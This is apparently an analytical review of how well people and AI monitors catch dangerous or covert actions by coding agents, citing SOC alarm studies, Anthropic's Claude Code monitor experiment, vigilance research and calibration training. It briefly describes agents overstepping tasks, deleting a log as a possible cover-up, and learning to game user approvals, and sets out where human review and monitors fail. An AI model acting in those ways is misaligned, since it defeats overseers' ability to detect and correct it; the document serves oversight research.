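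One participant in the 86% group felt that only a few alarms definitely needed escalating, but escalated many more so that no threat would go unnoticed. This person had at least two levels of suspicion but only one button to report them. On average, participants in that group escalated about 15 alarms, of which about five were real.

Layman and Roden also describe a 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues. One group practiced on a set of alerts in which 52% were real, and the other on a set in which 12% were real. When both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real, the first group caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms. Practice with many violations may therefore teach reviewers to recognize them, even if it gives reviewers the wrong idea of how often they occur.

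### Correct decisions with poor explanations

University volunteers may not judge alarms as professionals do. For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese tested 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC on six cases from the center's own records. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a true or a false alarm and to explain why.

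The analysts decided correctly in 60 of 72 instances, or 83%. But an analyst who dismissed everything would have scored 67%, because the researchers had classed four of the six cases as false alarms. For the two real threats, five of the 24 answers were wrong or missing.

Analysts correctly explained only 22 of their 60 correct decisions. All 12 analysts recognized a scheduled security scan as harmless, and eight correctly explained that the asset database identified the scanner. Eleven correctly dismissed alarms about a developer's network traffic, but only one could say that a firewall rule specifically allowed it. Some admitted the traffic had just seemed normal.

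The low figure doesn't prove that the analysts were guessing. They had about five minutes per case, and some may have understood more than they wrote. The answer key was also open to dispute. Moosmann and colleagues counted a Windows connectivity check as a false alarm, but a footnote describes it as a true alarm because that machine should never have produced such traffic.

Self-confidence was a poor guide to the quality of explanations. One of the three weakest participants finished in 18 minutes and expressed high confidence, but had not looked at details such as the addresses involved. The researchers did not collect a probability for each case, so the study doesn't measure calibration, but it suggests that an organization should ask reviewers for their main reason along with a probability. If a reviewer gives a log deletion 2% because "it looks normal", a colleague can't tell whether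 the reviewer checked what was in the log.

Better presentation of evidence may help more than a different response scale. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), people investigated alerts with and without an AI assistant. One version of the assistant raised their accuracy from 65% to 87% and cut the average time per alert from 187 to 142 seconds. Participants correctly identified none of the false positives without help and 54% with that version. Each participant saw only a few alerts, and another version of the assistant didn't improve results overall. But if people miss the evidence that an alert is false, asking them for a probability instead of a flag won't help them find it.

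### How exclusions accumulate

When a rule produces too many false alarms, analysts often add an exclusion, an instruction not to raise an alert in certain circumstances. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran describe a rule that reported the deletion of important scheduled tasks. Upgrades of Microsoft's Defender antivirus program delete and recreate such tasks, so each upgrade raised an alert. The rule's maintainers stopped these alerts by excluding all deletions by machine accounts.

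Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organizations use, to find out what happens to such exclusions. They found that maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. They estimate that 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years. The study covers a shared collection, and staff at a single SOC might review their exclusions more or less often.

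Exclusions persist partly because they prevent the alerts that normally prompt someone to reconsider a rule. Maintainers also did not seem to revisit exclusions sooner when they mattered more. An exclusion lasted about as long when its rule was the collection's only one for an attack technique as when other rules covered the same technique.

An exclusion in effect gives every future case of a certain kind a probability of 0%. Teams that review AI agents will be tempted to add exclusions when the same harmless action keeps reaching them. If reviewers have recorded probabilities, the team can distinguish actions they consistently rated at 0.1% from those they rated at 5% and passed anyway. This would help the team choose its exclusions, but someone would still have to decide when to review those exclusions.

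### Three problems called fatigue

People use "alert fatigue" to mean too many cases, learned distrust of alarms, or tiredness. These problems can occur together but need different remedies.

When there are too many cases, analysts can't investigate them all, even if they stay alert and trust the alarms. Asking first-line reviewers to report a probability for each case doesn't shorten their own queue, because they have to read a case before they can judge it. It helps the people who receive the escalated cases, who can start with the ones most likely to be attacks. It may also help reviewers who are afraid to leave anything out. Analysts at SOCs that serve outside customers told Alahmadi and colleagues that they felt pressure to report every suspicious alarm, partly for fear of appearing incompetent or incurring fines. If they could report probabilities, they could pass on a 3% suspicion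 without presenting it as an attack, although the same fear might lead them to inflate the figure to 30%.

Learned distrust means people respond less to alarms from a source that has often been wrong. In experiments that Layman and Roden summarize, operators who learned that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to about that share of its alarms. This is a poor strategy if they can't tell which alarms are real. If a quarter of the alarms are real and an operator responds to a random quarter of all alarms, the operator misses three-quarters of the real ones, and three-quarters of the responses go to false alarms. When operators had no way to check an alarm, they tended to respond to all of them or to none.

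The usual example of learned distrust is the theft of customer data from the retailer Target in 2013. A new detection tool flagged the attackers' software and a SOC in Bangalore passed on the alarm, but the main SOC in Minneapolis did not act. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that staff there may have been skeptical of the tool, while Kokulu and colleagues say the reasons are unknown.

Graded reports could relieve distrust more directly than the other two problems. When every alert looks the same, people can only trust or distrust all of them. A harmless case among alerts marked with a 2% probability would be no reason to doubt those marked 40%, provided both figures prove accurate. The monitor would have to supply such probabilities to restore a reviewer's trust in its alerts, and the reviewer would have to supply them to keep an investigator's trust in escalations. The experiments on alarm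 reliability gave people one figure for a whole system, so they don't show whether figures for individual alerts would have this effect. Explanations may also matter, since one analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that it was hard to respect alarms from tools that did not show why an alarm was raised.

Graded reports are unlikely to help with tiredness, meaning a loss of attention or energy over hours or weeks. Choosing between 2% and 5% may even take more effort than pressing a button. Layman and Roden found no difference between their groups in reported effort or frustration, but their sessions lasted only about an hour. Participants decided faster as the session went on, and the researchers could not tell whether this was due to learning or tiredness.

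### Severity levels and rankings

SOCs already rate alerts by severity or priority instead of only flagging them. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 47% of respondents said they processed alerts by severity rating. One manager interviewed by Kokulu and colleagues described five priority levels, with deadlines from 30 minutes for the most urgent attacks to 48 hours for the least urgent. The team met its deadlines 87% of the time.

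Severity levels are quick to use and take account of harm, which a suspicion probability does not. But in SigmaHQ's format, a rule's author sets its level in advance. The certutil rule has the level "medium", so every alert it raises is "medium", whether an administrator or an attacker ran the program. The level can help an analyst judge which kinds of attack would be worst, but not which of a hundred alerts from the same rule is most likely to be a real attack.

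Rankings can use more of the evidence in each case. Yang and colleagues tried a simple method that scores each type of alert by its rarity, then adds up the scores of the different types a machine triggers in one day. In the later part of their data, the machines involved in all three successful attacks had unusually high scores. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran describe more elaborate research systems, including one that groups and scores related events so that analysts need to inspect far fewer of them.

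A team that can open exactly 50 cases a day needs only a good ranking to choose them, so the scores don't have to be calibrated. But the team can't tell from a ranking when to stop. The supercomputing center had three known successful attacks in 578 days, each lasting a day, so on at least 575 days no machine on the list, including the top-ranked one, had a known successful attack under way. Calibrated probabilities would have been low for every machine on nearly all those days, but three attacks are far too few to calibrate them.

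## Why reviewers miss rare dangerous actions by AI agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers more direct evidence than SOCs do. By default, it used to ask for permission before running a command or editing a file, which made every user a part-time reviewer. In August 2026, Anthropic made an AI monitor the default reviewer for individual and team subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) defends the change partly with an experiment that compared the monitor with people.

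### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran. The monitor judged the same commands.

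| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the monitor blocked 89%. Only six testers stopped a command that the monitor let through.

People also blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed level. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or whether the command's timing was random, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. The decline explains little of the overall result, because if everyone had done as well as the early group, testers would have blocked about 17% of the commands instead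 of 13.6%.

The test probably suited the monitor better than ordinary work would. Testers had nothing of their own at risk, and approving a destructive command in a disposable environment is not obviously a mistake. The monitor is mainly meant to stop irreversible and destructive actions, and it is worse at catching actions that are wrong only because nobody asked for them. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that an earlier version of the monitor missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Users working on their own projects know what they agreed to, an advantage the testers largely lacked.

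Anthropic was also justifying a product change, and it still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. These reservations make the size of the gap uncertain, but they hardly explain a difference as large as 800 commands versus six.

### Commands and plans

Figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all commands were harmless, though Anthropic takes the figure as a sign that many people click through without reading. How users avoid the prompts is more informative. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to permit practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched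 off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of file damage by agents, 105 of which involved a failure of user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

When Claude Code proposes a plan, on the other hand, users reject it 39% of the time. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent is about to do, so users can compare it with what they want. To judge a command, they have to work out what code will do to a computer, which takes more knowledge and often requires information that the prompt doesn't contain. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) wanted to know whether an action matched their intentions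 and whether they could undo it, as well as whether it was permitted.

This doesn't show that people are good at catching dangerous plans. Plans are probably much less frequent than commands, so reviewers can give each one more attention. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for changes, and many rejected plans were presumably harmless. A plan may not mention the dangerous step. The agent that deleted the log file in the earlier example would have proposed to fix a crash. Still, the contrast between plans and commands is a reason to ask reviewers how likely a command is to go beyond the task, not just whether to allow it.

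### What a hit rate leaves open

Anthropic's testers could only approve or block each command, so a tester who saw a 10% chance of disaster and approved anyway looks the same in the results as one who never read the command. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that a detection rate alone can't separate poor sensitivity from reluctance to report. A false alarm rate, the share of harmless commands the testers blocked, would help, but Anthropic didn't publish one.

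The missing false alarm rate matters a lot. The table below applies the bell-curve model described earlier to a hit rate of 13.6% and three guesses at the false alarm rate. The last column gives the hit rate the same testers would reach if they relaxed their criterion until they blocked 5% of harmless commands.

| Assumed false alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Hit rate at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
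| 13.6% | 0 | 5% |
| 3% | 0.8 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 64% |

If the testers blocked harmless commands as often as dangerous ones, they could not tell the two apart, and their probability estimates would add nothing. If they blocked only one harmless command in 1,000, they could tell the two apart fairly well but wanted to be nearly certain before blocking one. An organization that had their estimates could then set a lower threshold for blocking and catch most of the dangerous commands. The middle row uses the 3% of prompts that ordinary users reject, a rate that may not apply to the testers.

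A better test would include enough harmless actions to measure both kinds of error. The user study in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) does this with 18 actions, seven of which go beyond the assigned task.

### Attention over a long session

The fall from 17% to 5% resembles one of the oldest findings in research on attention. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people watching for occasional brief signals detected fewer of them after the first half hour. In one task, a clock hand moved in regular steps and observers had to notice double steps. Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed.

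Observers may detect fewer signals because they demand stronger evidence, become worse at telling signals from other events, or stop attending for a while. If they demand stronger evidence, which is a shift in response bias, graded reports should be able to recover the signals they miss. A 1979 experiment by Raja Parasuraman supports this. Listeners judged a stream of sounds for 45 minutes, in which about one sound in 15 was a target, and rated their confidence on a four-point scale after every sound. Hits and false alarms both declined in all four versions of the task. But sensitivity, calculated from the ratings, fell only in the version where sounds came quickly and listeners had to compare each sound's loudness with a remembered standard. In the other three, the ratings still separated targets from other sounds as well as before, even though listeners reported fewer targets.

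Later studies found losses of sensitivity more often. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found them across a wide range of tasks. Thomson and colleagues replied that many such losses could be illusions. When people raise almost no false alarms, a stricter criterion lowers the hit rate but can barely lower the false alarm rate, so calculated sensitivity falls. Thomson's team asked people to watch for the names of four-legged animals and included some names of other animals as lures, which produced more false alarms. When they compared only responses to targets and lures, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared but the shift in bias remained. Klein and Feltmate accept the warning but think dismissing every reported loss goes too far.

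Researchers can also separate the causes by varying how obvious the signals are, because someone who misses an unmistakable signal was probably not paying attention. McCarley and Yamani used this method with 99 young adults in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021) and found evidence for all three causes. In a preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (2023), Inman, Sato and colleagues attributed most of the decline to stricter criteria and lapses of attention.

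Most of these tasks involve sights and sounds, while a reviewer of AI agents reads. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley used a task closer to a reviewer's work in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. They told participants to imagine they were cybersecurity officers and showed them four three-digit numbers every 1.5 seconds, representing activity on four servers. A high average suggested an attack. Among the 180 people in the analysis, lapses of attention rose from 5% to 7% of trials between the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute session. The criterion did not change, and the hit rate fell by only about one percentage point.

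Twelve minutes is short, and one trial in five was an attack, far more than a reviewer of AI agents would see. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that time alone would cut the hit rate of people reading commands by two-thirds. By the end of a session, Anthropic's testers had also seen a longer run of harmless prompts, which may have taught them to expect only more harmless ones.

### When targets are rare

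Mackworth's signals vanished after a moment, but a permission prompt can wait for an answer. It is more like the images that radiologists and airport screeners examine, which, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, stay in view until the searcher moves on. People still miss more targets in such images when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of simulated bags that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites later studies that found the effect even in trained radiologists and, in work by Wolfe and colleagues, in American airport screeners.

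*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) found the same effect in a task closer to AI review. Participants each handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, although each participant at that rate faced only three. Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which people become more likely to miss the remaining attacks as automatic defenses remove more of them.

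Whether the paradox applies to an AI monitor depends on which commands the monitor sends to the reviewer. If it blocks most dangerous commands without showing them to the reviewer, who still checks all the others, dangerous commands become rarer among those the reviewer sees. If it sends only suspicious cases, dangerous commands become more common among them, as in the earlier example of 10,000 cases.

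The prevalence effect appears to be mainly a response bias. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers shifted toward answering "absent" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their sensitivity hardly changed, with an average difference of 0.13 that could easily be zero. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished. Few of the experiments used target rates below 1%, so they provide little evidence about violations as rare as those in AI review.

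Graded reports may recover fewer of the missed targets than those figures suggest, because a failure to look can raise c just as reluctance to report does. Take the earlier reviewer who flags 90% of violations and 5% of innocent cases, with a d′ of 2.9 and a c of 0.18. Suppose this reviewer starts to read only half of the cases and passes the rest unread. The hit rate falls to 45% and the false alarm rate to 2.5%, so d′ drops to 1.8 and c rises to 1.04. The reviewer now appears less able and much stricter, although their judgment of the cases they read hasn't changed. Asking for probabilities would not recover the violations in the unread cases, because the reviewer has nothing better than the base rate to report for them.

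There is good evidence that people look less when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes eye-tracking studies in which searchers looked directly at fewer objects in each image as targets became rarer. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. Those reports explained most of the prevalence effect, and in several analyses the target's rarity explained almost nothing more. This surprised Dewis and colleagues, who still think that rarity has some direct effect. Their experiment relied on self-reports and did not control when participants'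 minds wandered.

No study shows how many of the dangerous actions missed by people reviewing AI agents are missed through reluctance to report and how many through inattention. In the laboratory, reluctance accounts for much of the attention decline and probably most of the prevalence effect, but some of what researchers measure as reluctance is inattention. Inattention may have played a larger part among Anthropic's testers, since they had other work to do and did not know that the prompts were the test. Their hit rate of 13.6% could mean that about 15% of them read the command and nine in ten of those blocked it, but it is equally consistent with a group of attentive but very reluctant reviewers. Recording how long each tester spent on the prompt would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

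### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

These effects appear within minutes or hours, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using AI agents also does lasting damage to the abilities reviewers need. Users have to get work done while overseeing an agent that produces more material than anyone can read, so they take shortcuts. The paper cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. As users do less of the work themselves, they also lose the skill to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation: the better a system works, the less prepared its operators are to take over when it fails.

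If developers treat a user's approval as evidence of success and train agents on it, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users would then check them even less carefully, and their approvals would become even less reliable evidence of success.

Anthropic's results fit this argument's claims about shortcuts and approving actions out of fatigue. The claim about lost skill has weaker support. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper with no new data, drawing on research into other kinds of automation, self-reports, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence doesn't establish that someone who has supervised coding agents for a year catches fewer violations than before. The paper presents the feedback loop only as a potential one.

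They also answer the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions in a plan that is already under way. This is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to oversee, but a less convincing reason to expect people to get worse at overseeing them, because experience may also teach people where agents tend to fail.

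Breaks or a change of task can help a tired reviewer, but not one who no longer understands the code. For lost skill, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. They also suggest that reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the system's recommendation. A suspicion probability could serve as that record. A company could test for lost skill by giving the same reviewers planted cases of equal difficulty every few months and comparing those who write code themselves with those who leave it to agents.

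## What calibration training teaches and what it has achieved

A calibration course gives people questions with known answers, asks how sure they are of each answer, and shows them how often they were right at each level of confidence. Someone who was right on only 70% of the answers they called 90% certain learns to claim less certainty or to look harder for reasons to doubt. Psychologists have tried such training since at least the 1950s. After some courses, trained people were still better calibrated than untrained people months later, but other courses changed nothing or made one kind of error worse.

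### Inside a typical course

*The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) describes a commercial course that Hubbard Decision Research sells online. The course takes three to four hours. Trainees watch six videos and take six tests, with 200 questions in all.

Each test has two kinds of question. For a true-or-false statement, such as one comparing how far Mars and Venus are from Earth, trainees choose an answer and state their confidence in it from 50% to 100%. The scale starts at 50% because a pure guess is right half the time. For an estimation question, such as what year Shakespeare was born, they give a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the answer.

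The first test is a benchmark with ten questions of each kind. Afterwards, trainees see the right answers and compare their score with the one their confidence implied. Someone whose confidence averages 80% over ten statements should get about eight right, and a score of six suggests overconfidence. About nine of the ten ranges should contain the true value.

Trainees then learn the equivalent bet test, which helps them find the number that fits their belief. Suppose a trainee says a statement is true with 80% confidence. The trainee imagines choosing between two games with a $1,000 prize. Game A pays if the answer is right, and Game B pays if a spinning wheel stops in a winning zone covering 80% of it. A trainee who prefers the wheel is less than 80% sure, and tries 70%, which shrinks the winning zone to match. If Game A now looks better, the right number is between 70% and 80%. The trainee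 keeps adjusting until the two games are equally attractive. For a range, the trainee treats each end as a separate bet at 95% and moves the end instead of the percentage.

A reviewer could use the same test on the deleted log file. Game A would pay if a full investigation proved a cover-up. A reviewer who first says 20% but would prefer a wheel with a 20% winning zone should try 10%, then 5%, and might stop at 3%. The wheel is less helpful for probabilities this low, because a 3% zone covers 11 degrees of the circle and a 1% zone covers less than 4, and few people are likely to have a clear preference between them. A jar of 1,000 balls with 30 or 10 winning ones might make the difference easier to grasp. The bet also reveals only what the reviewer already believes and adds no evidence about what was in the log.

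The next technique, which the psychologist Gary Klein called a premortem, can prompt people to look for more evidence. Trainees assume that their answer is wrong, explain how that could have happened, and adjust the answer if the explanation is plausible. A reviewer who gave a 3% chance that the deletion was a cover-up would imagine that investigators had proved it was one and ask what they had found. They might have found a refused database request much earlier in the session, which the reviewer can then look for. A reviewer who gave 60% could likewise imagine that the deletion proved to be routine.

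The remaining tests alternate with feedback, and the last four have 20 questions of each kind. Trainees learn that they are not yet calibrated if their score on the 20 statements differs by more than two from the score they expected. This standard is rough, because a perfectly calibrated trainee who was 75% sure of every answer would fail it about one time in five by chance.

### Three kinds of feedback

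Outcome feedback is the right answer, given after each judgment, for example that a deletion was routine. Performance feedback compares people's stated confidence with how often they were right. A reviewer might learn that of the cases they gave a 20% chance of being violations, only 4% were. Environmental feedback is information about the subject itself, for example that a company's agents clear old logs every night.

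Stone and Opel tested the last two on 84 students who knew little about art history. For each slide of an artwork, the students stated the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the work came from the later of two periods. They judged 100 slides before training and 100 after, half of them easy and half hard. One group received performance feedback, in which an experimenter spent a few minutes explaining each student's calibration graph and advised against unjustified extreme answers. Another group heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and a third got no feedback. The table gives the results for the hard slides, before and after training.

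| | Performance feedback | Art history lecture | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | 19 → 11 | 18 → 18 | 19 → 17 |
| Discrimination index (higher is better) | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but didn't help students tell the periods apart. The lecture improved discrimination but didn't reduce overconfidence, and on the easy slides it increased overconfidence from 4 to 11 percentage points. Stone and Opel suggest that these students knew they had learned something but overestimated how much. They recommend combining the lecture with performance feedback.

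Calibration training can't replace knowledge of the subject. Someone who answers 50% every time gets a Brier score of exactly 0.25. On the hard slides, students who had received performance feedback scored slightly worse than that, and only the lecture group scored better. Reviewers who don't know what concealment looks like in a transcript would probably gain more from lessons about agents than from a calibration course, although the lessons might also make them overconfident.

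The evidence on outcome feedback is mixed. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) treats it as ineffective. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, found that in earlier experiments, giving people the right answers tended to help when all the questions were about the same thing, such as which of two causes of death is more common, but not when each question was about something different. In their own experiments, people forecast inflation for unnamed countries. Those who learned the actual figures became less overconfident, and the improvement lasted after the feedback stopped. More frequent feedback did not help further, and total error did not clearly fall, because the individual forecasts became more erratic.

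Sessions from one coding agent at one company are more closely related to each other than the questions in a general knowledge quiz are. This is a reason to expect outcome feedback to help reviewers somewhat, if the organization can find out the right answers.

### Improvement after one lesson

The best-known training study is *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). In its first experiment, participants answered 200 general knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions. After each session, they spent a few minutes discussing their calibration graph and scores with an experimenter. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result. About a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before the training.

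Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, also found a sudden improvement. They asked people to forecast 55 football games in each of four weekly sessions. Feedback about calibration helped, and the improvement came in a single step between the second and third sessions. Telling people only the results had very little effect. Another group received feedback about discrimination and, according to Stone and Opel, did not improve on any measure.

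People rarely master a difficult skill in one step. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggested a simpler explanation, that participants improved suddenly because they had learned to adjust the numbers they reported. Someone who notices that their 90% answers are right only 75% of the time can start saying 75% without getting any better at recognizing which answers are doubtful.

A later test supports this explanation. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 500 test questions to 15 of the people they had trained three months to a year earlier. The questions were new to these people, except for some who had seen them during training without learning the answers. The study compared the 15 with 12 untrained people and with eight experts who knew the research on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff.

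| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Mean confidence minus share correct | +5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Share of answers stated as 100% certain | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Share of those answers that were correct | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty (1 is ideal) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

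The trained group had less than half the calibration error of the untrained group, and its claims of certainty were much more reliable. This is evidence that the effects of training can last. But trained people were no better at noticing when a question was hard (last row). When the share of correct answers rose by ten percentage points from hard to easy questions, their confidence rose by only about three points.

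Lichtenstein and Fischhoff therefore warned that the trained group might have been lucky. Its members got about two-thirds of the answers right in this test, as they had at the end of their training, and they had learned a level of confidence that suited questions of that difficulty. They were underconfident on the easy questions and overconfident on the hard ones. A reviewer who trains on difficult cases could likewise be underconfident in ordinary work, when most cases are easy.

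All eight experts, by contrast, were underconfident, apparently because they were so determined to avoid overconfidence, the error they studied. Warning reviewers about overconfidence could make them overcorrect in the same way.

### Forecasting tournaments and expert forecasters

The largest body of favorable evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers estimated the chances of political and economic events, such as Russia testing an intercontinental missile by a certain date. One team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned some of its forecasters to receive training.

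*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen et al., 2016) reports on all four years. The training took less than an hour, and trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than the control group's. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers et al., 2014) gives four reasons for the team's success: training, teamwork and prediction markets, grouping the best forecasters into elite teams, and better methods for combining forecasts.

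Besides calibration, the lessons taught forecasters to start from the base rate of similar events, revise their estimates as evidence arrived, average independent estimates and watch for common biases. The 6% to 11% figure is therefore evidence for the lessons as a whole, not for calibration training alone. The forecasters were also mostly well-educated volunteers who chose their own questions and could see how they ranked against others.

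*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore et al., 2017) analyzed three years of forecasts by thousands of people. Overconfidence was only 3% overall and 1% among forecasters who had both training and a team, which left little room for improvement in calibration. Overconfidence was most visible in the most confident forecasts. As events drew closer and information came in, confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate.

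Shorter training may also help. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2024), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of training on the harder version of the app modestly reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores. The app's questions were not about football, so this is some evidence that general practice can carry over to another subject. But the analysis depended on matching similar students, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues regard the result only as a proof of concept.

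Some people become well calibrated through their work. Kelly and Mandel name weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, all of whom get timely feedback. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain knows by the next evening whether it rained, and will make similar judgments many more times that year. Bridge players find out at the end of each hand whether they made the contract they bid. Stone and Opel note that meteorologists also receive explicit calibration training, unlike many doctors and clinical psychologists.

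These comparisons can't show how much of the calibration comes from feedback, because people who are bad at judging odds may leave such fields or never become experts. Reviewers of AI agents also work under very different conditions, since they may never learn whether a case they passed was innocent and may go months without seeing a serious violation.

### Lower confidence or better judgment

Kelly and Mandel tested the Hubbard course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions and 20 estimation questions about the populations of large cities. The study had no control group, and half of the analysts took the second test within a day of finishing the course.

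The course seemed to make the analysts much less overconfident on the estimation questions, though they remained somewhat overconfident. The published averages imply that their 90% ranges contained the true population about 40% of the time before the course and about three-quarters of the time after it.

On the true-or-false questions, the analysts were underconfident before the course and more so after it. Their accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, a difference that could be chance, but their confidence fell further. If they had become better at judging their own knowledge, their confidence should have risen. Improvement on one task also did not correlate with improvement on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made people less confident.

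The course materials may have encouraged underconfidence. They include more examples of overconfidence than of underconfidence, and in the premortem, people consider only why they might be wrong. Because there was no control group, some of the improvement on the estimation questions could reflect practice with that kind of test, but practice alone is unlikely to explain the greater underconfidence on the other questions. An organization would therefore need to know whether its reviewers are overconfident or underconfident before buying such a course. Kelly and Mandel cite an earlier analysis of more than 2,000 real intelligence forecasts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. The course might make people like them worse calibrated.

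Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, ran two experiments with control groups, in which 610 and 871 people decided which of two cities had the larger population and stated their confidence. One group learned the right answer after every question. Another group also received a score for each answer, based on a simplified version of the logarithmic score, and learned after each block of questions whether they had been overconfident or underconfident. Neither group's calibration improved.

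These experiments are the strongest evidence against simple automated training because they were large and tested exactly the kind of feedback that software can deliver cheaply. Their results also conflict with the pattern Niu and Harvey found, since all the questions were about city populations and outcome feedback still didn't help. The subject matter probably doesn't explain the failure, because more than half of the questions in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's follow-up also compared populations, and their trained participants did well.

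One possible explanation is that people need someone to explain their results. In the successful studies by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff and by Stone and Opel, an experimenter discussed each person's graph with them. Martin and Mandel note that effective programs usually involve intensive sessions with experienced facilitators. But the football app had a modest effect without a teacher, and none of these experiments compared the same feedback with and without a teacher.

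A recent experiment shows that people can become better calibrated without instruction. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices estimated the probability that images showed a type of immature white blood cell that can be a sign of cancer. Half of the images showed one. Participants first judged 100 images and saw the right answer after each, then judged another 100 and saw an AI system's prediction after each. They then took a final test without help.

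The AI system was right 94% of the time, but its original probabilities were more cautious than that accuracy justified. One group saw these cautious probabilities, another saw corrected, more certain ones, and a third saw only the system's yes-or-no answers. Calibration improved only in the first group, whose average calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041. According to the fitted curves, when a typical member of that group gave an image a 1% chance of showing an immature cell, it showed one about 23% of the time before the participants saw the AI system's predictions and about 7% of the time afterwards.

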